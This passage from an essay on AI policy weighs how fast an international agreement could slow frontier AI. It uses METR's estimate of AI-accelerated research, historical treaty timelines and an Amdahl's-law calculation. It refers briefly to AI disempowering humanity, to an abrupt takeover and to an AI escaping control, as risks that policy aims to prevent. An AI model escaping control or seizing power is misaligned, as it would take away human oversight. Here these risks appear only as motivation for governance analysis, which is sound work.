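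METR thinks the true acceleration factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though that figure is also very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People at Anthropic still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

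The estimate warrants caution. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. But Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR found no clear obstacle to rapid progress in the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that forecast.

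### How little a short delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run to postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that the model behind this figure probably underestimates the effect slightly. The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have discovered in the meantime.

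A waiting period does more, because it delays the use of each new model to build the next. The group estimated how far different waiting periods would push back two milestones. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland considers generous.

| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
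|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, so they are better for comparing policies than for predicting dates. Even the longer wait adds much less time than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a company three months ahead of its competitors would lose half its lead by delaying six weeks, while the world would gain only a few days. A company therefore has little reason to delay alone, which helps explain why both companies want common rules. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety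 decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

### The slowness objection

Agreeing on common rules takes time, and many people think there is too little of it. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He is arguing for faster lawmaking, but this delay is also the most serious objection to pivotal processes. If AI becomes able to disempower humanity before an agreement takes effect, even a good agreement will be too late.

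The objection has some force even if AI advances at a constant pace, but it is stronger if AI speeds up AI research more than it speeds up politics. At double the old pace, AI would make four years' worth of progress during a 24-month negotiation. If the pace then doubled again every year, it would make almost nine years' worth. So if a government waits until AI is better at helping with the treaty, the time left may shrink faster than the work does.

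A slow process can also produce rules for the wrong thing. The European Commission published its draft of the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A treaty that caps training compute would have the same problem if better methods made the cap obsolete before it took effect. Companies that expect a ban may also hurry to finish their largest training runs before it starts.

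Defenders of pivotal acts can point out that a company with a sufficiently powerful AI could act alone and avoid all of this, including ratification. But the company would first have to build that AI, and the treaty is supposed to prevent anyone from doing that in a hurry.

### How long agreements have taken

Three treaties and the EU AI Act give a rough idea of how long treaties and laws normally take. Times in the table run from the start of formal negotiations, or from the first full draft for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the AI Act.

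| Agreement | Start | Final text | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 59 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 55 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 25 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | 39 months |

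Some of these took longer than their starting dates suggest. Diplomats had been discussing the ozone layer since 1982, and the United Nations had called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961. Measured from those dates, the Montreal Protocol took seven years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than eight. None of the four would have fitted into the window of three months to two years that Yudkowsky described to Ngo.

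A law's duties may also be delayed after it enters into force. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July. The first of those dates is more than six and a half years after the Commission's draft. The amendment delaying the duties took only about eight months, which suggests that lawmakers can change an existing law much faster than they can create one.

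Nearly all of the 59 months listed in the table for the Partial Test Ban Treaty were deadlock. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to inspect underground tests. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept three. Then the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They finished the text in Moscow in less than two weeks, and the treaty was in force within three months of the start of those talks. It helped that only three governments had to agree, and that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all of them the previous October.

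The Montreal Protocol was quick for other reasons. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so governments had clear evidence of damage. A few chemical companies made most of the harmful gases and could develop substitutes. Governments had also signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, which gave negotiators a framework. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members could later tighten the limits without ratifying a new treaty.

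An AI treaty would share some of these advantages, since two governments matter far more than the rest and a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. But its negotiators could not leave out activities just because they are hard to inspect. Underground nuclear tests continued for decades after the 1963 test ban without destroying the world, while one hidden AI project might destroy it. Frontier AI also has no ready substitute, as the old refrigerants did, although companies could keep selling their existing models.

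### How much time AI could save

Suppose an AI treaty would normally take 24 months, about as long as the Montreal Protocol. Some of that time goes on work that AI can speed up, such as drafting, checking legal language and designing inspections. The rest goes on cabinet decisions, hard bargaining between leaders, votes in legislatures, and sending inspectors to data centres. If AI makes a share *a* of the process *s* times as fast, the time left is

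24 × (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*) months.

With 40% of the work going ten times as fast, this comes to 24 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 15 months. Even an infinitely fast AI would only reduce it to 14.4 months, because ratification and political choice would take as long as before. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up.

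The last column below shows how far AI would progress during the negotiations if it advanced at twice its old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| Share of the process that AI makes ten times as fast | Length of the process | AI progress in that time, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 48 |
| 20% | 20 months | 39 |
| 40% | 15 months | 31 |
| 60% | 11 months | 22 |
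| 80% | 7 months | 13 |

At the old pace of AI research and without AI's help in the talks, AI would advance by 24 months' worth of progress during a 24-month negotiation. If AI speeds up 40% of the diplomacy tenfold but also doubles the speed of AI research, the negotiation ends sooner, but AI advances by 31 months' worth in that time. To keep the figure at 24, AI would have to speed up about 56% of the diplomacy tenfold. With 40% sped up, the figure falls to 20 at the low end of METR's range, where AI advances only 1.3 times as fast as before, and rises to 46 at the high end.

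The 40% is an assumption, and it may be too generous. The formula treats the stages as consecutive, but lawyers often draft while ministers are still arguing. If the ministers take longer, faster drafting saves no time. AI could also lengthen talks by finding more objections to every clause. Anthropic's staff have met a similar limit in their own work. In informal polls reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the company's best model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR found that the company as a whole was improving its models only about twice as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, but notes that speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor.

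### Can a crisis speed up politics?

The calculation assumes that the political part of the process takes as long as usual, but the test ban shows that it sometimes goes faster. After five years of failed talks, three governments finished a treaty in under two weeks. The same crisis also led Washington and Moscow to agree to set up a hotline in June 1963, two months before they signed the test ban. If a frightening AI incident had the same effect on Trump and Xi, most of the 14.4 months that even an infinitely fast AI can't remove might disappear.

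The events of 2026 partly support this. Only 17 days separated Amodei's September essay from the White House Accord, and both came soon after the incident at Hugging Face. But the signatories could move that fast because they had agreed to very little, and none of them had to close a data centre or admit a foreign inspector.

Relying on a crisis is also risky. The incident has to be bad enough to change minds but mild enough to leave people in control, and if Christiano is right that a takeover could be abrupt, there may be no such warning. Even a clear warning can lead governments to respond badly. After an unexplained attack by AI agents, the US and China might each suspect the other of ordering it and speed up their own military AI. The new incident channel could be valuable then, if officials have agreed beforehand what they will tell each other.

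### Buying time with early steps

The AI Futures Project wants governments to pause before negotiating, the reverse of the usual order. The United States would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary.

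How well this works depends on the size of that lead. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a complete American pause would use up the lead before a 15-month negotiation ended. On Trump's estimate of 12 to 18 months, the lead might last just long enough. thezvi believes the lead is larger than Amodei thinks, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up.

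The two presidents could avoid some of this danger with a smaller joint step. They created the incident channel without asking any legislature to ratify it, and could announce a temporary halt to the largest training runs in the same way. Countries have also applied treaties provisionally while ratification was pending, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until 1995.

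Informal halts are fragile, though. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The halt lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. If an AI halt lasted as long and then collapsed in the same way, both sides could end up racing harder than before, but negotiators would first have had more time than the 25 months the Montreal Protocol took.

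The larger obstacle is that neither government wants to start. The AI Futures Project's report *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a joint pause, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

### Preparing before there is agreement

The negotiators in Moscow worked so quickly in 1963 partly because the United States and Britain had presented a draft of a partial nuclear test ban in August 1962. Nobody had accepted it then, but it was ready when the politics changed.

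Negotiators of an AI agreement could prepare in the same way. If experts finished the technical 40% of the work before formal talks began, the remaining process would take 14.4 months, the same as if an infinitely fast AI did that work during the talks. Preparation and AI assistance therefore remove largely the same delay, so people can gain most of the benefit without waiting for better AI. MIRI's draft treaty is a start. Governments could also register their chips, test inspection equipment and let officials from both countries practise inspections at a data centre that holds no secrets.

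Some of the voluntary steps of 2026 are useful mainly as preparation. Embedded evaluators don't slow AI companies down, but they are learning how to check what happens inside one, and the US and Chinese governments would need to know how to do that before they could trust a halt. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, and it could develop tests for a later law to adopt.

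Preparation takes few resources, so it is worthwhile even if a treaty looks unlikely. But it does little about the 60% of the process that depends on political decisions. Trump opposes slowing down because he believes the United States is winning, and a finished treaty text would not change that belief. Evidence that a rushed American AI could escape American control might change it, as might a Chinese offer to stop, if inspectors could verify compliance.
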